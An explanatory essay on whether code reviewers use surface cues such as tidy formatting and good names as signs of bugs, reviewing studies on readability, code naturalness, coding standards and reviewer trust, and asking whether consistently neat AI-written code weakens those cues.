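# Clean-looking AI code and the cues reviewers use to find bugs

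## What code reviewers look for, and the claim about clean AI code

Code review is the examination of code by someone other than its author, usually before the code becomes part of a working product. Companies and open-source projects rely on it to catch mistakes, keep code readable and spread knowledge of a system among its maintainers. AI systems now write some of the code under review, and some programmers think reviewers can no longer rely on messiness to warn them of bugs. AI systems write neat code whether or not it works, so the neatness may reassure reviewers who ought to be checking.

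### How a review works

On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, a review starts with a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the stages. A programmer makes the change in a separate copy of the code and opens the pull request. Reviewers see which lines the change adds or removes and comment on them line by line, while automated checks run the project's tests. The author revises the change, and someone merges it into the shared version once reviewers approve it and the required checks pass.

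This is a much lighter process than the formal inspections of the 1970s and 1980s, which required a panel to meet. *Modern Code Review*, a study of code review at Google, used logs of 9 million reviewed changes. According to a reader's summary, *Notes on Paper "Modern Code Review"* (2019), the median change touched 24 lines and the median number of reviewers was one.

Coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks with little supervision) now write entire pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of over 400,000 pull requests that OpenAI's Codex agent opened on GitHub within two months of its release.

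Google's guide for reviewers lists design, functionality, complexity, tests, naming, comments and style as things to check. According to Abseil, a Google site for programmers, reviewers at Google often split the work when a change needs more than one approval, with a colleague checking that the code is correct and an owner of that part of the codebase checking that the change belongs there. Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers at Microsoft and found that catching defects was the main motive for review, but that reviews were less about defects than people expected.

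### Two kinds of defect

Part of the explanation is that "defect" covers two kinds of problem. A functional defect, also called a bug here, makes the program behave wrongly. A maintainability defect, such as a misleading variable name, doesn't affect behaviour but makes the code harder to read or change.

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) counted both kinds of defect in two settings. Mäntylä sat in on nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering-design software, recorded them, and classified every issue the reviewers raised. The second setting was a university course in which 87 students, in 23 groups, reviewed short Java programs and handed in logs of what they found. The researchers call maintainability defects "evolvability defects".

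| | Company reviews | Student reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 9 | 23 |
| Defects found | 388 | 371 |
| Functional defects, share of all findings | about 20% | 13% |
| Maintainability defects, share once false alarms are out | 77% | 85% |
| Of the maintainability defects: structure of the code | 55% | 44% |
| Of the maintainability defects: naming, comments and other documentation | about a third | almost half |
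| Of the maintainability defects: layout | about 10% | about 10% |

Excluding false alarms, which are reports of bugs that don't exist, roughly four out of five findings had no bearing on whether the program worked. Siy and Votta's *Does the Modern Code Inspection Have Value?* (2001) earlier found that 60% of the issues in a set of inspections had little or nothing to do with visible behaviour. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified over 1,400 changes made during review in two projects and found a ratio of about 75 to 25 between changes that didn't affect function and those that did.

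In both of Mäntylä and Lassenius's settings, programmers had tested their code before the review, and testing removes bugs but not bad names. Reviews of untested code would presumably have produced more functional findings. The proportions also describe only what reviewers reported. Nobody knew how many bugs the code contained, so the study gives no detection rate (the share of the bugs present that reviewers find). Reviewers could have caught nearly all the bugs or hardly any and still reported a low share of functional findings.

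Layout, such as indentation, made up only a tenth of the maintainability defects. Together, layout, naming, comments and other documentation accounted for about a third of the genuine findings in the company and just under half of those among the students. The reviewers treated these features as things to fix, whereas the claim about AI-written code concerns their use as clues to bugs.

### One bug in two versions

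Suppose a pull request adds a small function to a program that monitors a temperature sensor. The function should return the average of the last few readings, or of all the readings if the sensor has not yet produced that many. Here is an untidy version, in the programming language Python:

```python
def avgLast(d,n):
  # quick avg, clean up later
  t=0
  for x in d[-n:]:
        t +=x
  return t/n
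```

And here is a polished version:

```python
def average_recent(readings: list[float], window: int) -> float:
    """Return the average of the most recent readings.

    Args:
        readings: Sensor readings, oldest first.
        window: The largest number of readings to average.
    """
    total = 0
    for reading in readings[-window:]:
        total += reading
    return total / window
```

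Both versions add up the last few readings and wrongly divide by the number of readings the caller asked for, even if fewer are available. If the caller asks for four readings and the sensor has produced only two, 10 and 20 degrees, the function divides 30 by 4 and returns 7.5 instead of 15. Dividing by the number of readings actually added fixes the bug. With four or more readings available, the function gives correct answers, so a quick test on a long list would not expose the bug.

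The computer performs the same steps in either case. What differs is a set of surface cues, features that a reader can see without working out what the code does:

| Surface cue | Untidy version | Polished version |
|---|---|---|
| Indentation | two spaces, then a jump to eight | four spaces at each level |
| Spacing | `t=0` beside `t +=x` | even throughout |
| Names | `d`, `n`, `t`, `x` | `readings`, `window`, `total`, `reading` |
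| Naming convention | `avgLast`, against Python custom | `average_recent`, the customary form |
| Comments | a note admitting haste | a full description of purpose and inputs |
| Type annotations | none | on every input and on the result |

A reviewer of the untidy version could easily write four or five comments about maintainability and never mention the division. The polished version gives a reviewer little of that kind to comment on. However, its description includes the phrase "the largest number of readings", which implies that there may be fewer, and a reader who takes those words seriously can check the last line against them. The presence of a careful comment is a surface cue, but a reader has to work out whether the code does what the comment promises.

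### Cue validity and cue use

Egon Brunswik's lens model is a standard way for psychologists to describe judgements of this sort. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Brunswik's Lens Model* as a picture with two sides. A person must infer something they can't see directly, such as tomorrow's weather, from cues they can see, such as today's temperature. One side of the picture shows how each cue relates to the truth, and the other shows how each cue relates to the person's judgement. In one early application, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to an inkblot test. The patients had also taken an ordinary IQ test, so the researcher could measure how well each feature tracked tested IQ and, separately, how much each psychologist relied on it.

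In code review, the hidden fact is whether the code has a bug. Cue validity is how informative a surface cue is about that fact. Cue use is how much a reviewer's judgement or attention depends on the cue. Both can be expressed as correlations across many cases, and either can exist without the other.

Suppose a company's records cover 100 untidy functions that look like `avgLast` and 100 polished ones that look like `average_recent`, with bugs in 30 of the untidy functions and 10 of the polished ones. The correlation between untidiness and bugs is then 0.25, so untidiness is a valid but weak cue. A reviewer who tries the same short list of readings on every function doesn't use that cue. If 20 functions in each group have bugs instead, the correlation is zero and the cue has no validity, but a reviewer who traces `avgLast` line by line and approves `average_recent` with little checking is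 still using it.

A researcher can use the pair of functions to measure use by giving the untidy version to some reviewers and the polished version to others, then comparing what they do. The pair cannot measure validity, which depends on how often untidiness and bugs occur together in real code, because the example puts the same bug in both versions. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, recount Brunswik's general complaint that experiments of this type, by varying each feature independently, break up combinations that occur in nature and may create some that never do.

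Dhami and colleagues note that Brunswik also assumed that people learn the validity of cues from experience and can switch to other cues when a familiar one becomes unreliable. The argument about AI-written code depends on both assumptions. Reviewers would have learned their habits on code that people wrote, and the dispute is over how quickly they switch cues.

### The claim in four premises

Working programmers have made nearly the same claim. tianpan.co's *Your Code Review Process Is Optimized for the Wrong Failure Mode* (2026) argues that AI-generated code is so consistently formatted and named that instincts "trained over years of spotting sloppy code" never trigger. Diomidis Spinellis writes in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that a language model builds its output from the most probable next pieces of text, so its code tends to look right even when it is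 faulty. By contrast, a reviewer can often catch a human author's mistake simply by thinking differently from the author. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "surface plausibility" for the quality of looking clean and professional whether or not the code is correct. Neither Spinellis nor the tianpan.co post measures how reviewers respond to it.

The invented company shows how the harm would happen. Suppose a reviewer finds 80% of the bugs in code she reads closely and 40% in code she skims, and she reads untidy functions closely and skims polished ones. With 30 bugs in the untidy functions and 10 in the polished ones, she finds 24 and 4, or 28 out of 40. Then an AI system takes over the writing and produces 200 functions, all polished, again with 40 bugs. The reviewer skims everything and finds 16. She finishes sooner, but she misses more bugs even though her habits and the number of bugs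 haven't changed. If she noticed the change and read everything closely, she would find 32, but the review would take longer.

That story needs four separate things to be true.

1. In human-written code, surface cues carry information about bugs. Project data would refute this if untidy code turned out to have functional defects no more often than tidy code of similar size and purpose. The comparison has to leave maintainability defects out, since untidy code has more of those almost by definition. Refuting this premise would weaken the claim without sinking it. If the 40 bugs had been spread evenly over untidy and polished human code, the reviewer above would have found 24 of them, and she would still drop to 16 once everything looked polished.

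2. Reviewers use these cues. The evidence against it would be an experiment in which people who receive the untidy version of a piece of code and people who receive the polished one read it with equal care and trust it equally. A difference in detection rate alone is hard to interpret here, because tidy code may also be easier to follow, which would push detection the other way. Measures of attention and confidence are needed as well. What reviewers say about their own habits counts for something, but they may be wrong about them.

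3. In AI-written code the cues carry less information. This could happen because nearly all of it looks polished, so that there is no variation left to learn from, or because the look varies but has nothing to do with correctness. A sample of AI-written code in which the faulty pieces looked messier than the correct ones, by as much as in human code, would refute it. Averages do not settle the matter. AI-written code could be cleaner than human code on the whole, or buggier, and its look could still separate good pieces from bad.

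4. Reviewers do not adjust enough, so they miss more bugs. (A miss is a functional defect that the reviewer lets through.) This fails if reviewers find at least as large a share of the bugs in AI-written code as in human-written code with bugs of comparable difficulty, whether because they distrust it and read more slowly or because they turn to other evidence such as tests. It is also possible for misses to rise for some other reason. Spinellis points to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems more than they deserve, and a reviewer with that tendency might approve even `avgLast` on learning that a machine wrote it. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to vary the look of the code separately from its provenance label, the mark that tells the reviewer whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

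## Whether messy human-written code contains more bugs

Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a large program, so researchers studying whether messy code is buggier have to use a proxy. Some use warnings from static analysis tools, which scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. Others find bug fixes in a project's history and treat the lines those fixes removed as buggy. Some warnings are false alarms or concern maintainability rather than bugs. Fixes are better evidence, but they cover only the bugs that somebody found. If programmers look for bugs mainly in odd-looking code, that code will have more known bugs even if bugs are spread evenly.

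### Names

Butler, Wermelinger and colleagues examined about 65,000 methods (Java's term for functions) in eight open-source projects for *Exploring the Influence of Identifier Names on Code Quality* (2010). They checked each name for ten flaws. For example, `strlen` fails because it isn't made of dictionary words or very common abbreviations, and `pagecounter` fails because it lacks the customary capital C. They then compared methods with and without each flaw. The closest they came to measuring bugs was checking whether FindBugs, a static analysis tool for Java, raised a warning about the method.

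In JFreeChart, a library for drawing charts, FindBugs raised a second-priority warning in 140 of 8,230 methods. Of those 140, 74% had a name containing a non-dictionary word, compared with 36% of the others. Methods with such a name were nearly five times as likely to have a warning (3.4%, compared with 0.7% of other methods), but the correlation between such names and warnings is only 0.10, because almost all methods of either kind had no warning. The correlation for the invented company in the previous section was 0.25.

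For the same flaw and class of warning, six of the eight projects showed a better-than-chance link. Hibernate showed no significant link, and in JasperReports, methods with odd words had fewer warnings. Butler and colleagues concluded that flawed names don't reliably predict warnings, because the link varies so much between projects. Flawed names were much more consistently associated with complexity and poor readability.

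Even the positive results may overstate the link between messy code and bugs. Some FindBugs warnings concern code that is merely hard to maintain, and Butler and colleagues did not check by hand how many of the rest were false alarms. Their simple two-way comparison also does not adjust for method length. One flawed name was enough to put a method in the flawed group, so longer methods had more chances to end up there, and they also had more chances to draw a warning.

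### Overall readability

In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer combined many surface cues into one readability score. They asked 120 students to rate the readability of 100 Java snippets, about eight lines each, from 1 to 5, deliberately without defining the term. They then trained a classifier to use simple features of each snippet, such as line length, indentation, blank lines, comments and the number of names per line, to predict whether the students found it more or less readable. The best classifiers were right 75% to 80% of the time, and the one they adopted agreed with the average rating more closely than a typical student did. Long lines crowded with names were the strongest sign of poor readability. Comments had about a third as much predictive power, and average name length had almost none.

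Buse and Weimer then scored the functions in fifteen open-source projects for readability. For twelve of the projects, they could also identify the functions containing a line last changed in a revision whose message mentioned a bug, which were 5,087 out of 111,670. They treated "less readable" as a prediction that a function belonged to this group, and they report a precision of 0.92 (the share of predictions that were right) and a recall of 0.51 (the share of the group that the predictions covered).

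These figures are hard to interpret. Buse and Weimer used equal numbers of functions with and without defects in their FindBugs test. If they did the same in the bug-fix test, their classifier must have marked only about 4% of the functions without bug fixes as less readable. Yet in JUnit and SoapUI, two of their projects, it marked between 44% and 71% of all functions as less readable, depending on the release. Their combined measure of precision and recall was 0.65, but marking every function as less readable would have scored 0.67 with equal groups. Functions with defects had worse readability scores on average in many of the projects, so there is probably some relationship, but its size is uncertain.

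### Unusual lines

A line of code can be tidy and still look out of place. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, measured this with a language model, a program that estimates how likely each piece of text is given the text around it. Theirs was far simpler than the models behind today's AI systems. It counted how often short runs of tokens (names, keywords and symbols) occurred in the project's other files and elsewhere in the same file. The entropy of a line is the average surprise of its tokens:

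H = −(1/N) × (log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the line, and each p is the probability the model assigned to one of them. A token with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit of surprise, and a token with a probability of 1/32 adds 5. The model learns from the project itself, so a line can have high entropy simply because it doesn't resemble the project's other code. Comments don't count towards entropy, and neither does indentation, which is not a token in Java.

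Ray and colleagues collected 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects by looking for words such as "bug" and "fix" in the messages that programmers attached to their changes. They compared the 88,058 lines that these fixes removed with 58 million lines that had stayed the same. The removed lines had higher entropy, most clearly where the fix was small:

| Fixes included | Extra entropy of buggy lines | Effect size | Chance that a random buggy line is more surprising than a random correct one |
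|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 lines removed | 1.67 to 1.80 bits | 0.56 | 65% |
| Up to 5 | 1.41 to 1.48 bits | 0.47 | 63% |
| Up to 10 | 1.13 to 1.18 bits | 0.37 | 60% |
| Up to 30 | 0.80 to 0.84 bits | 0.26 | 57% |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The last column converts it to a percentage, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve; chance would give 50%. Ray and colleagues suggest that larger fixes also include lines that weren't wrong, which would shrink the difference. A smaller check on three C and C++ projects gave similar results.

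Entropy helps find the bug in one of their examples but not in another. In Netty, a networking library, a programmer called the method `setSuccess` where the same file had called `trySuccess` three times before. The wrong line had an entropy of 5.96 bits, and the corrected one had 1.34. In the other example, a programmer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` from elsewhere and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The faulty line had low entropy because the project already contained similar lines, and correcting it raised the entropy by 5.75 bits.

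Ray and colleagues also tested whether a person with limited time should read the most surprising lines first. They scored each ordering by how many bugs it would find and how early. Ordering by entropy alone scored only 17% better than a random order for someone reading 5% of the lines, but nearly twice as well as random for someone reading 20%. They raised the 5% result to more than double the random score by comparing each line only with lines of the same type, such as loops with loops, and giving more weight to types that had often been buggy. That put the method level with FindBugs and PMD, another static analysis tool. However, a reviewer cannot see a type's record of past bugs on the page.

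Buggy lines were so rare in the data, about one for every 660 unchanged lines, that a selection with twice the hit rate of a random one would still consist almost entirely of correct code. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Relationship between Defects and Source Code's Unnaturalness*, confirmed that buggy lines are often more unusual than correct ones, but found that fewer than 1% of the lines selected for unusualness alone were buggy.

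In the later version of the paper, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2016) used a different set of 7,139 fixes and also found that the effect was stronger for bugs that programmers fixed quickly. This may be because odd-looking bugs are easier to notice. If so, normal-looking bugs stay hidden for longer, and records of known bugs make unusualness look like a better cue than it is.

### Coding rules

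Many companies have a coding standard, a list of rules that may cover style, hazardous language features or both. MISRA C, first published by a group of car companies in 1998, restricts programmers to a safer subset of the C language. Boogerd and Moonen tested its 2004 version on two projects at the chip maker NXP. Neither project had enforced a coding standard, so the code contained many violations.

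The first project, studied in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2008), was driver software for a device that let phones receive television. While the team was adding features, no coding rule showed a significant link between violations and open faults. Once the team turned to fixing bugs, many rules did, although for some of them the link was negative.

Boogerd and Moonen (2009) studied the second project, a component for television sets, in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*. This time they traced individual lines through about 40 releases to see whether developers later changed them to fix a fault. Taken together, violations had no relation to faults. Ten of the 88 rules they could test picked out faulty lines better than chance at a 5% significance threshold, so a few of those could be due to luck alone. Ranking files by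 violations of the best rules explained 5% of the variation in their ranking by faults in the first release and 11% in a later one.

Three of the ten successful rules concern conversions between types of number, which can silently change a value. An architect on the project thought these three might be related to known faults, but considered the other seven less harmful. The conversion rules have little to do with neatness, because a reader has to know the types involved to spot a violation. Two of the ten rules, one about names and one about documentation, are closer to surface cues. In the files under active development, 25 of the 65 violations of the naming rule were on lines that developers later repaired, as were 4 of the 22 violations of the documentation rule.

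Only one rule, about declarations, predicted faults in both projects. Butler and colleagues note that four rules about names appeared in both studies but had no consistent effect. Even though the two projects belonged to the same company, a reviewer who learned which violations mattered on one team could easily have been wrong on the other.

### Indentation and mixed styles

None of these studies directly tests whether badly indented code, like the untidy `avgLast` function, has more bugs. Buse and Weimer's classifier includes indentation and blank lines, but they compared only its combined score with bugs. The entropy measure excludes spacing.

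The nearest evidence on mixed styles comes from Butler and colleagues, who measured how well each naming flaw predicted warnings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wrongly capitalised names such as `pagecounter` scored between 0.56 and 0.71 in some projects and no better than guessing in others. Names that mix two conventions, such as `FOO_bar`, did not reach 0.55 in any project.

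### Why mess and bugs occur together

The simplest explanation is that the bug itself looks odd, as in the Netty example. Such a cue could work whoever wrote the code, because it would appear wherever the same mistake did. But fixing the bug should then also remove the oddness, and the evidence on this conflicts. Ray and colleagues found in 2015 that entropy fell by about 1.5 bits after the smallest fixes. Jiang and colleagues found that repaired lines were on average as unusual as the buggy ones. When they planted bugs automatically, the affected lines did not become significantly more unusual.

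Jiang and colleagues have the better data because they used collections of bugs from which changes unrelated to the repair had been removed, whereas Ray and colleagues acknowledge that programmers sometimes reformat or reorganise code in the same change as a fix. The oddness of buggy code seems to belong to that part of the program, whether or not the bug is there, except with bugs involving checks, where repairs did make the code more ordinary.

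Messy code could also cause bugs. A misleading name might lead the next programmer to use a value wrongly. If so, neat code would prevent some mistakes, whether a person or an AI wrote it. To test this, researchers would have to tidy some code, leave similar code alone and count the new bugs in each, which none of these studies did.

The remaining possibility is that mess and bugs share a cause. A difficult task, a hurried author or a succession of authors with different habits could each produce both. Butler and colleagues suggest that poor names may reflect an author's poor understanding of the problem. Buse and Weimer found that the readability of JUnit, a testing tool, dropped and its FindBugs warnings rose over the same releases, as its developers introduced a completely different interface. The redesign could easily have caused both changes.

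Their bug-fix test also fits this explanation, because they scored the latest version of each function, after the repair. If those functions were still less readable, the bug can't have been the reason. But their readability score correlated only weakly with the number of possible paths through a function, so difficulty in that narrow sense can't be the full explanation. None of these studies recorded how rushed the programmers were or compared code by how many people had worked on it, so they didn't directly test the common cause, though it remains plausible.

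The invented company shows how untidiness can be a valid cue to bugs without causing them. Suppose that its programmers wrote half of its 200 functions in a hurry, and that 40% of the hurried functions have a bug and none of the others do. Hurried programmers usually leave a mess, so 75 of the hurried functions are untidy and 25 are polished. Untidiness itself doesn't affect whether a hurried function has a bug, so there are 30 bugs among the company's 100 untidy functions and 10 among its 100 polished ones, as before. If someone then tidies all 200 functions without changing what they do, the 40 bugs remain, but a reviewer can no longer tell which functions are more likely to have them.

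Using an AI system that always writes neat code would have much the same effect. A hard task might still lead to bugs, but reviewers would no longer have messy code as a warning. The cue would no longer be valid unless the AI system's bugs were unusual in some way of their own.

Human teams can also weaken the cue by enforcing code style. Cactus, one of the projects in Butler and colleagues' sample, requires code to pass an automatic style check before it enters the shared version, and they found very few significant links there between flawed names and warnings. Cactus was also by far the smallest project, with 926 methods, so real links may have been too hard to detect. One flaw, non-dictionary words, still scored above 0.9 there as a predictor of the most serious warnings.

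### How strong each cue is

| Surface cue | Strength as a sign of bugs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual lines | Weak but real | Several sets of bug fixes show it, in more than one language, but it is useless for picking out single lines |
| Flawed names | Weak and unreliable | The link is to warnings rather than confirmed bugs, and it disappears or reverses in some projects |
| Poor overall readability | Probably weak | The reported figures are hard to reconcile with one another |
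| Broken coding rules | None in general | A few rules work in a given project, and they are mostly not about appearance |
| Bad indentation and mixed styles | Unknown | None of these studies isolates indentation, and the evidence on mixed styles covers only names |

Only a weak form of the first premise therefore holds. Surface cues help a little in finding bugs in human-written code, but not enough to justify skimming code that looks tidy. In JFreeChart, a reviewer who skimmed every method without an odd word in its names would have skimmed 37 of the 140 methods with warnings.

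## How the look of code changes a reviewer's trust and attention

Untidiness is only a weak sign of bugs in human-written code, but the second premise is that reviewers rely on it anyway. They could do so in at least three ways, each of which would lead to a different kind of mistake on neat code.

A reviewer might judge the whole of `avgLast`, the untidy function that averages sensor readings, to be careless and trace every line, then skim the polished `average_recent`. He might instead notice a local oddity, such as the line `t +=x` with its jump in indentation, and look harder at that spot. Or he might see a running total followed by a division, recognise the usual way to compute an average, and move on without checking what the code divides by. That could happen with either version, because both contain this familiar pattern.

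### When a reader stops checking

Psychologists developed the heuristic-systematic model to explain how messages persuade people. Heuristic processing means judging by a rule of thumb, as when a voter looks only at a candidate's party. Systematic processing means examining the relevant information, as when a voter compares what the candidates propose. People can do both at once, and a first impression can bias the closer examination that follows, especially if the message is ambiguous.

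In the model, people keep examining the message until their confidence in their judgement reaches a level that satisfies them, called the sufficiency threshold. A strong wish to avoid mistakes raises the threshold, and tiredness or indifference lowers it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer wants to be 80% sure a function is correct, and each line she traces adds 10 percentage points to her confidence. The polished version looks professional, so she starts at 60% and stops after two lines. She starts at 40% with the untidy version, so she traces all four lines of its body, including the faulty division in the fourth. If the software controlled a medical device and she wanted to be 95% sure, she would trace all four lines of both versions. A neat look therefore shortens the review only when the threshold is low enough for a first impression to provide much of the confidence she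 needs.

Alarcon, Militello and colleagues (2017), in *A Descriptive Model of Computer Code Trustworthiness*, asked experienced programmers how they had judged other people's code in real situations. The answers fell into three groups: how well the code performs, how easy it is to understand from looking at it ("transparency"), and the reputation of its source. Here too, how much trust the programmers required depended on their circumstances, including the consequences of failure. Alarcon and Ryan (2018), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Computer Code*, then adapted the heuristic-systematic model to programmers deciding whether to use code they did not write.

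### Tidy code, trust and reading time

The main test of the model on code is *Application of the heuristic-systematic model to computer code trustworthiness* (Alarcon, Gamble and colleagues, 2017). The researchers took 18 Java classes (a class is a unit of code that groups related data and functions) and varied three features:

- Readability, which they lowered by misusing capital letters, braces, indentation and line breaks. These are all surface cues.
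- Organization, which they lowered by scattering related functions, declaring variables badly, handling errors poorly and making the order of steps hard to follow.
- Source, which a heading above the code gave as either "Reputable" or "Unknown".

Walter, Gamble and colleagues, in *Developing a Mechanism to Study Code Trustworthiness*, varied the readability and organization of code, each at a high, medium or low level. A medium class generally had three to seven flaws, and a low one had more. They made the flaws consistent in the medium classes, as if one badly trained programmer had written the code, and inconsistent in the low ones, as if the author was careless or several people had worked on it. They removed all comments. Despite the flaws, every class compiled and did what it was supposed to do.

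In the first study, 53 professional programmers with an average of 13 years' experience looked at images of the classes. They rated each one's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 and decided whether they would use it, giving a reason if not. The second study repeated the task online with 73 programmers who averaged nearly 8 years' experience. The times below are adjusted for how much people wrote.

| Feature | Level | Trust, professionals | Seconds spent, professionals | Trust, online group |
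|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | High | 4.85 | 171 | 4.98 |
| | Medium | 4.05 | 190 | 4.78 |
| | Low | 4.11 | 207 | 4.76 |
| Organization | High | 4.02 | 191 | 4.59 |
| | Medium | 4.49 | 169 | 4.93 |
| | Low | 4.50 | 208 | 5.00 |
| Source | Reputable | 4.59 | 203 | 5.08 |
| | Unknown | 4.08 | 175 | 4.60 |

The professionals trusted the most readable classes about three quarters of a point more than the least readable ones, and spent 17% less time on the most readable classes. Their trust fell between high and medium readability but no further between medium and low, so a few flaws lowered trust as much as many did. Their reasons for rejecting code also show that they noticed the flaws, with 56 remarks about low-readability classes mentioning them.

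People trusted better-looking code more and spent less time on it, which fits the claim about AI-written code. But they may have spent less time because well-formatted code is quicker to read, as Alarcon and colleagues acknowledge. A programmer who checks every line of a tidy class in 171 seconds and every line of a messy one in 207 has been equally thorough with both. The study recorded only how long each page was open, so it cannot distinguish faster reading from skimming. It also had no planted bugs, so it could not show whether spending less time led people to miss more of them.

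The results for time also held up poorly online, where none of the three features had a significant overall effect. Readability seemed to matter only for highly organized classes, where average times rose from 67 seconds to 105 and then 135 as readability fell, but no two levels differed significantly. The effect on trust reappeared but shrank to about a fifth of a point. The online participants earned $10 rather than $50 and worked unsupervised, while the professionals were mainly military programmers and contractors, who may be used to stricter standards. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that the online group had a lower sufficiency threshold. The online participants might also have been doing something else while the page was open.

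Both studies share a more basic weakness, which is that each combination of readability, organization and source appeared in only one class. There were 18 combinations (three levels of readability, three of organization and two sources) and 18 classes. The "high readability" classes were therefore different programs from the "low readability" ones, and part of any difference in results could come from what the programs did or how long they were. For example, one readable, well-organized class from an unknown source contained code for setting up a server, and several participants objected that they would never take server code from a stranger. Averaging over the six classes at each level of readability reduces this problem but does not remove it, and repeating the experiment with the same classes does not help.

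The problem is worst for particular combinations. Among classes with low organization and an unknown source, the professionals gave the class with medium readability a trust rating of 2.89 and the one with low readability 4.19. That gap is larger than the overall effect of readability and runs in the opposite direction. The online group rated the same two classes almost equally. It would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from results like these.

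### When a bad impression shortens the review

The effects of organization and source make it harder to say that a good impression leads to less reading. Both groups trusted well-organized code less, the opposite of what Alarcon and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suggest that disorganized code made people investigate further, and that people came to trust the code as they understood it. But the professionals spent the least time on moderately organized classes and trusted them about as much as the least organized ones, so extra study cannot fully explain the result.

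The professionals trusted code from a reputable source more, as expected, but contrary to the prediction, they also spent 28 seconds longer on it. Some of them apparently gave up on code from an unknown source without examining it closely. In *The Influence of Personality on Code Reuse*, Ryan, Walter and colleagues describe this as a "select-out" process, in which a bad first impression leads to less reading because programmers abandon code that looks too difficult to be worth understanding.

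The heuristic-systematic model can explain both results. On this model, people who spend less time on code that makes a good impression have reached their threshold early, while those who spend more have been persuaded by the impression that the code deserves proper study. Because the model can explain either outcome afterwards, neither gives it much support. Alarcon and colleagues did, however, state their predictions about time in advance. Among the professionals, the prediction about readability was correct, the one about source was wrong, and the one about organization was partly supported.

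The participants were choosing code to reuse, and abandoning code is also easier in that situation than when reviewing a colleague's change. A programmer looking for a library can try another. A reviewer usually has to respond to the pull request, although she can send a messy one back for tidying before looking for bugs. Messy-looking code might therefore make a reviewer read more closely or put off close reading, and these experiments do not show which is more common.

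Later work from the same group doesn't settle the question. *Effects of Reputation, Organization, and Readability on Trustworthiness Perceptions of Computer Code* (Alarcon, Gibson and colleagues, 2020) split 54 online programmers among the combinations of the three features instead of showing everyone all of them, which left an average of only three people per combination. The code's source affected how people saw it. Unlike in the 2017 study, people tended to prefer code that was either clearly organized or clearly disorganized, particularly when readability was low. Ryan and colleagues studied the reuse decision and found that a programmer's general tendency to trust others did not affect willingness to reuse code. However, their 73 participants match the 2017 online group so closely in age, experience and preferred language that they are probably the same people.

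### Where odd-looking code draws the eye

Eye trackers record fixations, the short pauses during which a reader takes in what is on the screen, so unlike reading times they can show whether a badly indented line attracts attention. Willis, Jessup and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, tracked programmers' eyes as they judged Java code for trustworthiness and reuse. The researchers had altered the readability, organization and stated source of some of the code. Programmers made more and longer fixations on the altered code. Wrongly capitalised names and badly written declarations drew the most attention compared with the rest of the code.

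This is the most direct evidence that local oddities catch a programmer's eye. It is less clear what this means for finding bugs, because a longer look may be a sign of suspicion or only of difficulty reading an unfamiliar form. Looking more doesn't always mean struggling, either. In a pilot study with ten people in each group, reported in *Using Eye-Tracking Data to Compare Differences in Code Comprehension and Code Perceptions*, Jessup, Willis and colleagues found that experienced programmers made more fixations than students, though they had expected fewer. All ten experienced programmers also correctly described what the first piece of code did, compared with six of the students.

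Even if a long look indicates suspicion, the reviewer may suspect the wrong line. In `avgLast`, the most oddly formatted line correctly adds a reading to the total. The bug is in the division on the next line, which has ordinary spacing. A reviewer drawn to the odd indentation might notice the division because it is nearby, or might fix the indentation and think the problem is solved. Willis and colleagues measured attention, trust and intentions to reuse code, so we can't tell from their results which happens more often.

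The amount of attention reviewers pay also does not always match their accuracy. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six proposed bug fixes to the charting library JFreeChart. The researchers labelled each fix as high or low priority and its author as a senior or junior developer, but they did not vary the look of the code.

| Label | Time spent | Correct judgements | Fixes accepted |
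|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 449 seconds | 70% | 56% |
| Low priority | 406 seconds | 63% | 50% |
| Senior author | 429 seconds | 68% | 54% |
| Junior author | 420 seconds | 65% | 57% |

The only significant difference in time was between high and low priority. The students gave more attention to the relevant tests when a fix was labeled urgent, and more to the changed functions when its author was labeled senior. Neither label significantly affected whether they judged the fix correctly or accepted it.

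With 222 reviews, only a difference in accuracy of around 12 percentage points or more would have been statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The paper also contains a passage and a figure caption that describe a different experiment, on programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which is another reason for some caution.

Most students in the study by Yabesi and colleagues said that the priority and seniority labels did not affect whether they accepted a fix, and the acceptance figures are consistent with this. Priority did affect their quality ratings, since they gave the same code higher marks when it was labelled urgent. Even so, the paper's conclusion that the students failed to recognise how much the labels influenced them seems too strong. When asked what mattered most, the students named functionality and passing tests most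 often (45% of answers), followed by code quality, mainly readability (26%), and how understandable the code and its comments were (22%). They therefore considered the look of code relevant, but they may have valued it for its own sake and not as a clue to bugs.

*Analyzing and Interpreting Eye Movements in C++* (Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues, 2024) applied models of how radiologists read medical images to the eye movements of 34 people reviewing code. Radiologists seem to take in a whole image very quickly and use that first impression to decide where to look. Ryan and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which programmers who spent longer scanning the code before reading any of it closely were better at finding defects. An initial scan can be part of a thorough review, but people scanning a program could be learning how its parts fit together, which has nothing to do with how neat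 it is.

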